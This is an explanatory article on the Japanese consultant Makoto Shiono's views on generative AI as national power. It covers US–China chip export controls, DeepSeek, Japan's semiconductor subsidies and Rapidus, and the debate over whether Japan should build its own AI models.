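# Makoto Shiono on AI, economic security and Japan's technology strategy

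## Who Makoto Shiono is and how he thinks technology becomes national power

Makoto Shiono (塩野誠) is a Japanese management consultant and investor who writes about technology and international politics. He is chief executive of Industrial Growth Platform, Inc. (IGPI), a consultancy that also invests its own money. He also heads the Emerging Technologies group at the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, which studies how states use economic means for political ends. Since 2023 he has written English columns for the institute on generative AI, election interference, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the Japanese car industry. In October 2025 he and four co-authors published a long report in Japanese, *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学*, which the institute lists in English as *The Geoeconomics of Generative AI Development Race*. His book *Digital Technology and the Dynamics of International Politics* came out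 in 2020, according to the institute's *Makoto Shiono* page.

In his work on AI, Shiono asks how a state can gain strength from a technology that private companies build and own, and what Japan can do while it trails the United States and China in AI.

### Career and business interests

Shiono studied political science in the law faculty of Keio University and earned a master of laws at Washington University in St. Louis. He worked at Citibank, Goldman Sachs, Bain & Company and the internet company Livedoor before joining IGPI, where he became a managing partner, according to a biographical note in 山田 (2026), *〈新浪剛史×塩野誠 特別対談後編〉全方位へ投資するのは無謀､｢量子コンピューター｣への集中こそが日本の勝ち筋だ*, a dialogue between Shiono and the business leader Takeshi Niinami on the business site Toyo Keizai Online. He became chief executive on 17 December 2025, according to IGPI's *Appointment of Makoto Shiono as CEO* (2025).

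According to the Institute of Geoeconomics, Shiono has also served on the planning committee of the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters and on two working groups, one on key areas for national standards and the other on the government's Green Innovation projects. He helped draft the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's ethics guidelines in 2017.

He also has a role at the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a public bank known mainly for lending to projects abroad. In 2017 IGPI and the bank founded an investment firm, JBIC IG Partners, which jointly launched the NordicNinja fund for startups in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Shiono is an executive officer of the firm, and the website of the International House of Japan, the institute's parent body, earlier listed him as the firm's chief investment officer. A 2023 legal change allowed the bank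 to buy stakes in Japanese startups, and in October 2024 it set up a Startup Investment Committee whose outside members include Shiono. In IGPI's *Building a Startup Ecosystem for Japan*, the JBIC executive Makoto Uchida tells him that the bank plans to invest 20 billion yen over three years, about 1 billion at a time, in at least ten companies.

Shiono advises and invests in companies affected by the policies he discusses. IGPI says he has 20 years of experience in private equity, has advised clients in many industries on strategy and acquisitions, and sits on the boards of three other companies (beBit, Septeni and Inclusive). According to the Toyo Keizai note, he also advises global companies on geopolitical risk. Economic security is a line of business for consultants. IGPI (2023), for example, published an article in its journal on how a company can set up an economic security office.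 In *Top message*, his statement as chief executive, Shiono tells prospective clients that boardroom discussion now runs "from AI to geopolitics".

Shiono's proposal that the government help developers obtain chips would give public support to an industry in which his firm may have clients or holdings. The author note under his columns lists his posts at IGPI and the bank, but not the companies he advises. None of this shows that any particular column serves a client's interests.

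### Economic security and the 2022 Act

Economic security, as Japanese officials use the term, means protecting the country against economic pressure from other states, chiefly by securing supplies, technology and infrastructure. They usually divide it into "strategic autonomy" and "strategic indispensability". Strategic autonomy, the defensive half, means not depending so heavily on one country that it could coerce Japan by cutting supplies. Strategic indispensability means having something that other countries need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers apply to silicon wafers, is a common example, because Japanese firms make most of the world's supply.

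The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 turned much of this into law. It has four pillars. First, the government designates critical goods, such as semiconductors, storage batteries and certain minerals, and supports companies that make their supply more secure. Second, operators of essential infrastructure, including power, finance and telecommunications, must submit plans for important equipment to the government before installing it. Third, the state funds research on critical advanced technologies, including AI, and sets up councils where officials and researchers share information. Fourth, the government can keep a patent application secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

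The Diet, Japan's parliament, has since revised the Act. The upper house passed the revision on 10 June 2026, as reported in しんぶん赤旗's *経済安保法改定が成立/参院本会議 米追随、監視対象拡大の懸念* (2026). The newspaper, known in English as Shimbun Akahata, belongs to the Japanese Communist Party, which opposed the bill. It describes the law as conscripting companies and research institutes into the government's security strategy and following Washington in dividing the world economy into blocs. The Liberal Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and several smaller parties backed the revision.

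### Who signed what in the 2025 report

Much of what follows, here and on chips and Japanese models, depends on the 2025 report, and Shiono did not write most of it. Its chapters carry individual names:

| Part | Subject | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Preface | Purpose of the study | Makoto Shiono |
| Introduction | Definition of power and power conversion | No name |
| Chapter 1 | United States | Kota Umeda |
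| Chapter 2 | China | Kousuke Saito |
| Chapter 3 | Europe | Kota Umeda |
| Chapter 4 | Japan | Makoto Shiono |
| Chapter 5 | Comparison and recommendations | Kousuke Saito |
| Executive summary, afterword | Findings and closing argument | No name |

Saito is a professor of international politics at Sophia University. Umeda worked at the defence ministry and then at Japan's space agency before joining the institute in April 2025. Erika Yatsunami and Risa Smith, both interns at the institute, did background research. According to a notice at the back, the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the institute's.

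The division matters most for the policy advice. In 2023 Shiono urged Japan to develop its own generative AI. The 2025 report proposes that Japan partly withdraw from the contest to build the largest models, but this proposal appears in Saito's chapter and the unsigned summary. Shiono led the group and wrote the preface, so he presumably accepts the report's general line.

### The power conversion argument

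In a September 2023 column for the Institute of Geoeconomics, *Will generative AI hold power in international relations?*, Shiono wrote that it was unclear whether science and technology are the same thing as power in international politics. He thought it natural to assume, however, that states compete in science and technology because they intend to convert them into power. His first example was Made in China 2025, the industrial policy that Xi Jinping launched in 2015 to make China a manufacturing superpower in ten sectors, partly by merging civilian and military technology. Three years later, US Vice President Mike Pence accused Beijing of building its factories on forced technology transfer and theft.

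The group explained the idea more fully in the introduction to the 2025 report, which starts from the textbook definition of power as the ability to influence what others do. A technology has that effect only when some mechanism turns it into military strength, industrial competitiveness or institutions that influence other states. The group uses the English phrase "power conversion" for this step. In his preface, Shiono writes that AI becomes national power only through a combination of money, people, compute and institutions. For a government, finding ways to use the most advanced model therefore matters as much as building it.

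A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, on which others can build many applications. Umeda's examples include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run such models. In 2023 Shiono equated computational resources with high-performance graphics processors, but the wider sense suits the argument better because the group, in the introduction, lists stable, cheap electricity alongside advanced chips and skilled engineers as a condition for developing frontier AI at home. The group estimates that only about ten countries meet all the conditions, but does not name them.

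The group then compares AI with the nuclear programmes of the Cold War. Both have drawn great powers into a race, but states monopolised nuclear technology, whereas AI came out of private software companies, which can publish what they make for anyone to use. Governments can therefore mostly just regulate and support AI, while companies, universities and investors do the inventing. The group calls this network an innovation ecosystem.

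Umeda's chapter on the United States gives figures for this claim. By July 2025, Amazon had put 8 billion dollars into the AI company Anthropic, and Google had put in 3.4 billion. By comparison, the Pentagon unit responsible for bringing generative AI into the armed forces had 100 million dollars for two budget years. A survey Umeda cites found that the United States employed 57 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022, against 12 per cent in China. American government policy changed with the election. The Biden administration had ordered developers of certain powerful models to report their safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked that order on the day he took office in January 2025.

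The contrast with nuclear technology is weaker for China. Saito describes an ecosystem in which the state sets the direction and local governments follow with funding. At least 17 local governments have issued vouchers that help AI startups pay for computing power. Private firms such as DeepSeek still build the models, so the Cold War comparison does not fully apply. But "private companies lead" primarily describes the United States, and how far it holds elsewhere depends on what a government is willing to fund and forbid.

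### A worked case: military planning

An example in Shiono's column shows what conversion would involve. A large language model, the kind of foundation model behind chatbots, can organize large amounts of information, which makes it useful to decision-makers, and it can hold a conversation, which makes it suited to training them. Shiono applied both points to the armed forces, where such a model could help control drones, draft operational plans and train personnel. He also suggested that planning might change fundamentally, because a model drawing on so much data could produce plans that humans would not have thought of. He listed AI-made disinformation as another military use.

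Suppose a military staff has to plan the movement of a brigade. An AI model could read the intelligence reports, supply tables and maintenance records, propose several routes and answer an officer's objections to each. This is only a capability, and any army with access to a similar model could have it. To turn it into military strength, a defence ministry needs secure computers to run the model, data the model can read, officers who know when to distrust its answers, a budget, and an office with the authority to test and buy the system.

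Umeda's chapter describes how the Pentagon assembled these pieces. It created a chief digital and AI office in February 2022, reporting to the deputy secretary of defence. In August 2023 it formed a task force on generative AI, which Shiono mentioned in his column a few weeks later as a sign that Washington saw the technology's potential. By December 2024 the task force had identified 15 uses, including operational planning, command and control, logistics, cyber operations and a range of office work. A new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, then received the 100 million dollars for trials, test facilities and support to small companies. The Pentagon turned to private companies for the models, and in July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

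This fits the argument well, because money, institutions and outside suppliers all had to come together, which took more than three years. But it does not yet show that the Pentagon plans better than before, since Umeda lists only inputs. He also warns that the army, navy and air force will need time to adopt the technology and will face bureaucratic obstacles. He concludes that the United States as a whole has not worked out a systematic way to turn its lead in generative AI into national power.

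In his 2023 column, Shiono listed possible uses of generative AI and then called it "an example of science and technology being converted to power". That wording is looser than the later report's standard, under which listing possible uses comes before conversion.

Umeda's conclusion also raises a difficulty for the theory. If the United States leads the world without a working plan for converting technology into national power, the plan may matter less than the companies. Saito's comparison in chapter 5 lends some support to this. He traces American influence to a largely self-contained ecosystem that many other countries rely on, which lets Washington apply pressure and resist it. In the terms of Japanese economic security, the United States has both autonomy and indispensability, and it gained them mainly through firms pursuing their own business.

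The unsigned afterword partly allows for this. Its formula puts technological superiority at the centre, but power also depends on the make-up of the ecosystem, regulation and the values behind each country's rules. The group attaches no weights to these factors, so a government cannot use the formula to work out how much good institutions make up for a shortage of chips. Europe has strict AI rules and few leading models, and the executive summary leaves open whether rules carry much force abroad without a technological base.

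Saito finds that Japan has all the parts an AI ecosystem needs, but he adds that having them does not mean Japan can use them to influence others. Investment is too small, specialists are scarce, and data centres and power supply lag behind those of the United States and China. He considers the shortage of graphics processors and other high-performance computing equipment especially serious.

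## Chips, export controls and the race between the United States and China

Saito's worry about graphics processors reflects the assumption, common until early 2025, that whoever has the most chips builds the best AI. In January of that year DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released R1, a large language model that works through problems step by step. It performed close to OpenAI's best models, and DeepSeek seemed to have built it with far less hardware. Many commentators compared the release with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch alarmed the United States in 1957. Shiono took up the comparison in *A ‘Sputnik’ moment in the global AI race*, an Institute of Geoeconomics column that the Japan Times ran on 3 July 2025.

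### DeepSeek and the case for talent

Governments have generally thought that a country needs advanced chips, electricity and top researchers to compete in AI. Shiono started from these conditions, which the 2025 report later repeated. DeepSeek appeared to be short of chips. It used Nvidia's H800, a cheaper and weaker processor than the H100 or H200, and reportedly spent 5.6 million dollars on training, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent. Meta and Google had paid billions for high-end processors. Shiono reasoned that if DeepSeek had really reached the top with so little computing power, other researchers would assume its team had made a major breakthrough.

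He therefore looked at the team behind DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started in July 2023. Liang hired for ability over experience. Many employees had graduated from leading Chinese universities such as Peking and Tsinghua, and very few had studied in the United States or Europe. In chapter 4 of the 2025 report, Shiono writes that only three members of the main technical team were known to have studied at Western universities (Stanford, Texas and Monash). Most of the employees' academic advisers had also trained in China. Shiono thought this greatly boosted China's confidence, because most top AI researchers had until then worked at leading American or British universities or at companies like Google.

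Asia Business Daily reported on a study of 201 DeepSeek researchers, of whom 49, about a quarter, had studied or worked in the United States. That is a good deal more than "very few", but the study counts jobs as well as degrees and covers far more people than the main technical team, which may explain much of the difference. The study still supports Shiono in concluding that China can train world-class AI researchers without relying on Western expertise.

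Shiono also warned that much about the model remained uncertain and that its capabilities "should not be overestimated". He was less cautious in his conclusion, writing that DeepSeek had reinforced the idea that "human talent is the true driver of AI competitiveness" and had given hope to countries with limited computing resources, including Japan. According to the column, however, DeepSeek's young employees had considerable freedom to use the company's computing resources, which suggests that access to chips mattered as well as talent.

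### What the 5.6 million dollars leaves out

The famous figure is for V3, the general-purpose model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, so it covers the computing time for training one model. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts points out that hardware, labour and experimentation made the full cost significantly higher. He still accepts that the saving was large, and compares the figure with an estimated 78 million dollars for training OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

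Roberts argues that DeepSeek was not a turning point. His case depends on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. As long as that tendency holds, efficiency gives a lab with few chips only a temporary advantage, because a lab with many chips can adopt the same methods and then apply more computing power. DeepSeek had made this easy by publishing its models, and Western companies had already experimented with many of its techniques. Roberts adds that DeepSeek obtained its H800s before the United States restricted them in October 2023. R1 is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese labs would cope under the tighter rules, and DeepSeek's founder has called access to chips the company's biggest challenge.

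Specialists in Washington disagreed about what the DeepSeek episode meant for export controls, the government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. In *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of views from fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, Rush Doshi described two camps. The first suspects that DeepSeek relied on a covert supply of advanced processors, and expects controls to matter more as future AI needs more computing power. The second thinks that DeepSeek got chips despite the controls, innovated around them, or both, and that the controls were therefore a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to loosen them. Another fellow, Sebastian Elbaum, thought scarcity had probably driven some of DeepSeek's gains, because engineers without the latest Nvidia hardware had to program their chips at a low level to get around limited bandwidth.

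Michael Horowitz, also at the council, expected less of export controls than either camp did. They "generally just buy you time", he said, and a country has to use that time to invest. If he is right, the measure of the controls is how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance, so one good Chinese model does not show that the controls have failed.

### Algorithms and compute in 2026

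The best new evidence for Shiono's side comes from Anthropic, an American company. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish also said on social media that more efficient training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times).

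Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data on three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. That stage also uses chips, so the data do not show that models can improve without compute.

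Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more compute than the figure of 10²⁶. backslashN was concerned that if frontier models need so little compute, international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters become harder to enforce. Export controls would have a similar problem, because fewer chips would be enough to train a dangerous or competitive model.

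Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by trying out ideas, and each trial takes processor time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets this out in a formula borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

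On these numbers, doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 per cent, and doubling compute alone by about 37 per cent. A lab with a tenth of its rival's research compute would need roughly 6.6 times the labour to keep pace. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on this particular equation. He uses the equation to explain why Anthropic's research has accelerated, and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up after accounting for growth in research compute.

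Applied to Shiono's argument, the formula makes talent slightly more important than chips, but neither is much use without the other. It also counts the work of AI systems as research labour, and those systems run on chips. A country short of processors would therefore be short of research labour as well as compute, however good its graduates are. Shiono came closer to this view in the 2025 report than in his column three months earlier. In the report, he names insufficient money and the resulting shortage of compute as Japan's main problem, then adds the number and quality of its researchers.

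### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and adapt it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models trail the best closed ones. For each release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on a common index. The research group Epoch AI has made a similar comparison using its own index, and Barry made one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

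| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 at release (Raschka) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 at release (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, best open-weight model (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
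| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The Kimi models come from Moonshot, another Chinese lab. By Raschka's measure, the gap at release has halved since R1. In the comparison of public and private tests, however, the gap was smallest around the time of R1. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement, since a lab can tune a model to questions it has seen. Raschka also says that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

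All of these estimates put China months behind the United States. China has not overtaken the United States, which the most alarmed commentators feared in 2025, and American controls have not put the frontier out of reach for Chinese labs. It is harder to say whether the controls lengthened the gap, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

Shiono's other warning about DeepSeek has held up better than his claim about talent. He wrote that an openly published Chinese model, combined with cheap Chinese chips, could become the standard for many nations, even if DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In December 2026 the strongest model that a government could run on its own machines was Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kat Duffy,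 another of the fellows Froman consulted, argued in early 2025 that the more Washington forces Chinese developers to economise, the more it risks making China the leader in cheap, energy-saving AI, which she said suits most countries better than ever larger models. The data do not yet show how many governments have chosen Chinese models, or whether they run them on Chinese chips.

### Export controls, Nvidia and political influence

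In his column, Shiono describes export controls as dividing American industry. Tighter limits on AI chips hurt Chinese developers, which helps the American technology companies that compete with them. Nvidia, which has a near-monopoly on those chips, loses customers. It has loudly criticised the limits, arguing that they weaken American competitiveness in the end because Chinese buyers who cannot get its products will pay for the growth of Chinese chipmakers instead. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be right. RUSI's Roberts reports that Chinese national and local governments have set aside tens of billions of dollars for domestic chipmaking, with very uncertain prospects.

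Shiono expected Washington to keep using export controls to protect its lead, but it has done so unevenly. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China, and in July, the month of his column, it told Nvidia it could resume selling the H20, a processor designed to stay within the American limits, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Sales later moved on to the stronger H200, which Shiono had listed among the chips more powerful than those DeepSeek used. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

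The United States tightened its chip controls again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on chip sales to data centres abroad. Officials wanted to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on top Nvidia processors they could not legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay. The announcement came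 in the week of a planned visit by Trump to China, while his administration was divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

Some chips may also reach China illegally. EconoTimes reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation in Singapore into the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, and that lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled the case. The case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company.

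Rented chips and possible smuggling make the DeepSeek dispute harder to settle, because outsiders cannot be sure how much computing power a Chinese lab has used. The rentals are also evidence against a strong reading of Shiono's claim about talent, since Chinese companies would be unlikely to rent processors abroad if gifted staff could do without them.

Shiono ends his column by arguing that as states compete harder for AI, the people who run AI companies gain political power, which governments then try to use for their own ends. In January 2025 Chinese state television showed Liang sitting next to Premier Li Qiang, and the next month Liang joined a roundtable with Xi Jinping. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in late January 2025, and Shiono cites speculation that the company wanted to influence chip rules. The H20 decision that July fits his argument, but the timing alone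 does not prove that Huang brought it about. The November 2026 rule restricted Nvidia's sales, so the company's influence in Washington has limits.

### Japan's chip subsidies and Rapidus

Japan takes part in this contest mainly by paying for factories. In chapter 4 of the 2025 report, Shiono describes a government plan to support AI and semiconductors with more than 10 trillion yen over the seven years to fiscal 2030. Officials hope this will help generate more than 50 trillion yen of public and private investment in Japan over ten years. The 2025 budget put about 300 billion yen towards the plan, including 100 billion to finance mass production of next-generation chips, 40 billion for basic research on AI chips and 31.8 billion for design facilities that companies can share.

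Shiono thinks the government had Rapidus in mind above all. The company, backed by Toyota, Sony and other large Japanese firms, planned to produce trial 2-nanometre chips in 2025 and start mass production in 2027. "2-nanometre" is the trade name for a generation of manufacturing technology that fits more transistors onto the same area than earlier ones. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that it had made working 2-nanometre transistors on test wafers at its plant in Hokkaido. To succeed in mass production, it also has to make large numbers of chips with few defects and find customers willing to move their orders from established manufacturers.

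Shiono explains the government's reasoning largely without judging it. The state pays during the early years, when a chipmaker cannot expect a profit, so that private investors will follow. The usual economic argument for such a subsidy is that the whole country benefits from a secure supply. If a conflict cut off chips from Taiwan, carmakers and hospitals would benefit from a plant in Hokkaido they had not helped pay for, and private investors have little reason to count that benefit. The usual argument against it is that some of the private money would have come anyway, and that officials are poor judges of which company will succeed. The 50 trillion yen target does not resolve the first objection, because it counts all investment, whether or not the subsidies caused it. Supporting Rapidus is also risky because it concentrates money on one company that entered the market late.

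The sums are large for Japan but modest beside American spending on AI. At 150 yen to the dollar, the rate Shiono uses elsewhere in the chapter, 10 trillion yen is about 67 billion dollars and 50 trillion yen is about 333 billion. Stargate, the project to build computing infrastructure for OpenAI, was announced at 500 billion dollars.

Shiono notes that not all of the support is for AI. Rapidus would manufacture chips that other companies design, as TSMC of Taiwan does for Nvidia, so even a successful plant would not by itself give Japan an alternative to Nvidia's processors. The government requested only 16.5 billion yen (about 110 million dollars) in the 2024 budget for the computing power that Japan's AI developers needed sooner. In the meantime, those developers depend on American suppliers, which Saito, in chapter 5, sees as a potential risk. The United States has used its power over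 chips against China, and not openly against its allies, but it also competes with Japan in industry.

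## Should Japan build its own AI models, and what should its companies do?

In his 2023 column for the Institute of Geoeconomics, Shiono argued that generative AI is a form of power because it can shape public opinion and drive robots, so "the strategy Japan must take is to develop its own generative AI". He wanted the government to help obtain graphics processors while companies and university researchers competed to build the models. He thought the race had only just begun and warned that Japan "must not drop out of the competition now".

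### The ideal of sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI that a state can develop and control at home, without depending on foreign suppliers. In chapter 4 of the 2025 report, Shiono calls this the ideal for a country that wants to keep its power and avoid foreign interference. It requires compute, skilled people, good domestic data, fast networks, suitable laws and a lot of money. In his view, the United States and China met these conditions in 2025. He does not rule out Japan meeting them too, but it had far less compute and no model with users around the world. Its developers wanted a national model but relied on American cloud services and other companies' open-weight models.

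Shiono thinks Japan is in a difficult position because it wants both some sovereignty and the savings that come from dividing AI development among countries. He writes that if Japan cannot own every technology itself, it should prioritize securing compute with allies and like-minded countries, continuing to develop models with Japanese-language data, and developing AI independently for national security. This is a narrower aim than in 2023, when he set no such limits on what Japan should build.

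### Money and people

For fiscal 2024, Japanese ministries requested about 164 billion yen for AI, 44 per cent more than a year earlier. Some 57 billion of this was for strengthening AI development, including the 16.48 billion for compute. In the same year OpenAI raised 6.6 billion dollars, or about 1 trillion yen:

1,000 billion ÷ 16.48 billion ≈ 61

OpenAI alone raised about 60 times what Japan's government requested for compute. The ratio exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI also pays salaries and other costs from that money, and large Japanese companies can buy processors without state help. But even the government's entire AI request was only about a sixth of what OpenAI raised.

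Private investors in Japan could not easily make up the difference. Shiono estimates that a company needs several billion yen to build from scratch even a small model with a few hundred million parameters (the numerical values adjusted during training). Few Japanese startups could raise that much. Sakana AI of Tokyo, whose founders include the former Google researchers David Ha and Llion Jones, was an exception. It raised about 30 billion yen in 2024 from Nvidia, American venture capital firms and large Japanese companies.

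Japan is also short of specialists. The education ministry aims for 2,000 AI experts a year and expects about 100 of them to be top-class. The University of Tokyo came 33rd in the 2024 Times Higher Education ranking for computer science. Shiono argues that breakthroughs occur with a certain probability, so the state should open AI research to more people. In chapter 5, Saito says low pay and traditional salary practices push good researchers to leave for foreign employers.

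One of Shiono's examples shows what Japanese researchers can do without a large budget. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo found that language models answered far more problems correctly when the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step". The result became standard knowledge among people who work with these models. The example supports spending on people more strongly than it supports building a national model, because the researchers used existing models.

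### GENIAC and the choice between small models and foreign ones

The government's main answer to the shortage of compute is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which the economy ministry and the public research funding agency NEDO began in February 2024. Companies apply with a plan for a model, and those the ministry accepts either arrange processor time with a supplier or use capacity the ministry has reserved in bulk. The state subsidises the bill in both cases. The scheme also supports trials and helps developers find partners.

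Applicants can train a model from scratch, continue training an existing one, including a foreign one, or fine-tune a model made in Japan. The first round mainly supported language models of around 100 billion parameters, and the second mainly supported models that handle images and other data as well as text. A University of Tokyo laboratory used the scheme to train Tanuki-8×8B from scratch. In August 2024 the laboratory reported that the model at least matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a Japanese test of conversation and writing, though OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4.

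Shiono sees GENIAC as a quick effort by the government to keep Japan competitive in AI. In the United States, large technology companies and venture capital firms would pay for the compute that GENIAC provides. The scheme gives Japanese engineers practice in building models, but it does not make Japan independent, since the ministry obtained the capacity from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Shiono groups Japanese developers by whether they build compact models of their own or improve the Japanese of a foreign open-weight model.

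| Model | Developer | Starting point | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| tsuzumi | NTT | Own model | 7 billion and 0.6 billion |
| cotomi | NEC | Own model | 13 billion |
| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Networks | Own model | 100 billion |
| Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B | ELYZA | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 70 billion |
| GPT-3, for comparison | OpenAI | Own model | 175 billion |

GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters as the larger version of tsuzumi. At two bytes per parameter, tsuzumi takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on one high-end processor, while GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and needs several. Tsuzumi is therefore much cheaper to run, and NTT can tune it for Japanese. The difference in size is a better guide to running costs than to quality, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and a small model trained with newer methods can outperform it.

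ELYZA, a subsidiary of the telecoms company KDDI, took a model from Meta, trained it further on Japanese text and then tuned it for Japanese users. Fujitsu similarly built its model Takane from Command R+, a model by the Canadian company Cohere. This approach saves most of the cost of training a model from scratch. Nobody can take back weights that a company has downloaded, but the company depends on the foreign developer to publish the next version.

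Another option is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Shiono thinks Japan can learn from it because a latecomer benefits from the leader's heavy investment. He mentions the suspicion that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models this way, and expects the method to become more refined. But the owner of the larger model can forbid such use or cut off access, so Japan would still depend on the companies it was trying to catch up with.

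### Saito's case for partial withdrawal

From the same shortages, Saito draws the harder conclusion that Japan is a middle power in generative AI, a state that can shape parts of the field but cannot lead it. He wants Japanese policymakers to accept this and stop relying on a vague faith in Japan as a nation of science and technology. He notes that Canada and the Nordic countries do not try to lead in every science. Because he thinks chasing the American and Chinese models would probably achieve little, he recommends that Japan step back from that race and spend its money on applying other countries' models in medicine, finance and manufacturing.

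The Japanese heading of this recommendation uses 撤退 ("withdrawal"). The unsigned executive summary softens this to "partial withdrawal", and the institute's English summary, *The Geoeconomics of Generative AI Development Race*, uses "shifting" in the heading. "Shifting" makes the proposal sound less drastic than it does in Japanese, but it suits the recommendation as a whole, because Saito also wants Japan to keep investing in models, training specialists and building infrastructure so that it does not fall behind.

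Saito supports his case with a comparison to the car industry. Japanese carmakers tried to develop their own operating systems, did not get good enough results and ended up buying from large foreign suppliers, but they did not immediately become less competitive. He thinks Japanese companies could likewise compete by building AI products on foreign models.

The comparison has limits. A carmaker can sell a car on its engine, safety and reliability even if another company wrote the operating system. In a diagnostic or legal service, the AI model may do most of the work the customer pays for, and the model's developer can offer a rival service. Saito warns that a country relying on foreign models may lose the ability to make its own decisions about AI and related data. He proposes working with countries that share Japan's values and keeping control over how people in Japan use the models, but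 such control would not help if a supplier raised its prices or stopped the service.

### How far Shiono and Saito differ

Shiono and Saito disagree less than the word "withdrawal" suggests. Neither expects Japan to match American or Chinese investment, and both want it to keep developing models, for much the same reason. Shiono fears that generative AI will become a black box to Japanese researchers, and Saito fears that Japan will lose the ability to follow work done abroad.

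Shiono and Saito differ on what a Japanese model is for. Shiono writes that a model whose safety Japan has checked will always be important for a sovereign state, while Saito wants investment in models to serve applications. If the government had another 10 billion yen to spend, Shiono's priorities would favour a better Japanese-language model. Saito's would favour a hospital system built on an American model, as long as Japan kept enough people who understood how such models work. Neither says how much money or how many people would be enough, so both positions are hard to turn into a budget.

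The difference matters most in defence. The executive summary lists defence among the fields in which Japan should apply AI, but Shiono wants autonomous development for security. The armed forces could partly meet both aims by adapting a foreign open-weight model and running it on their own computers. They would then control its daily use, but not the development of its successor.

### Robots, agents and cars

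Shiono's advice to companies is mostly a forecast of where generative AI might make money. In 2025 he thought it was unclear how the trillions of yen invested in it would pay off. He considers robotics promising because, by his figure, Japan has half the world market for industrial robots. A factory robot repeats the same movement quickly and precisely. With a language model, a robot might also carry out an unfamiliar request, such as fetching a coffee from a table, by working out the steps and choosing movements to match. Google tested this idea with PaLM-SayCan. In his 2023 column Shiono also described Google's UniPi, which generates a video of a task for a robot to use as a guide.

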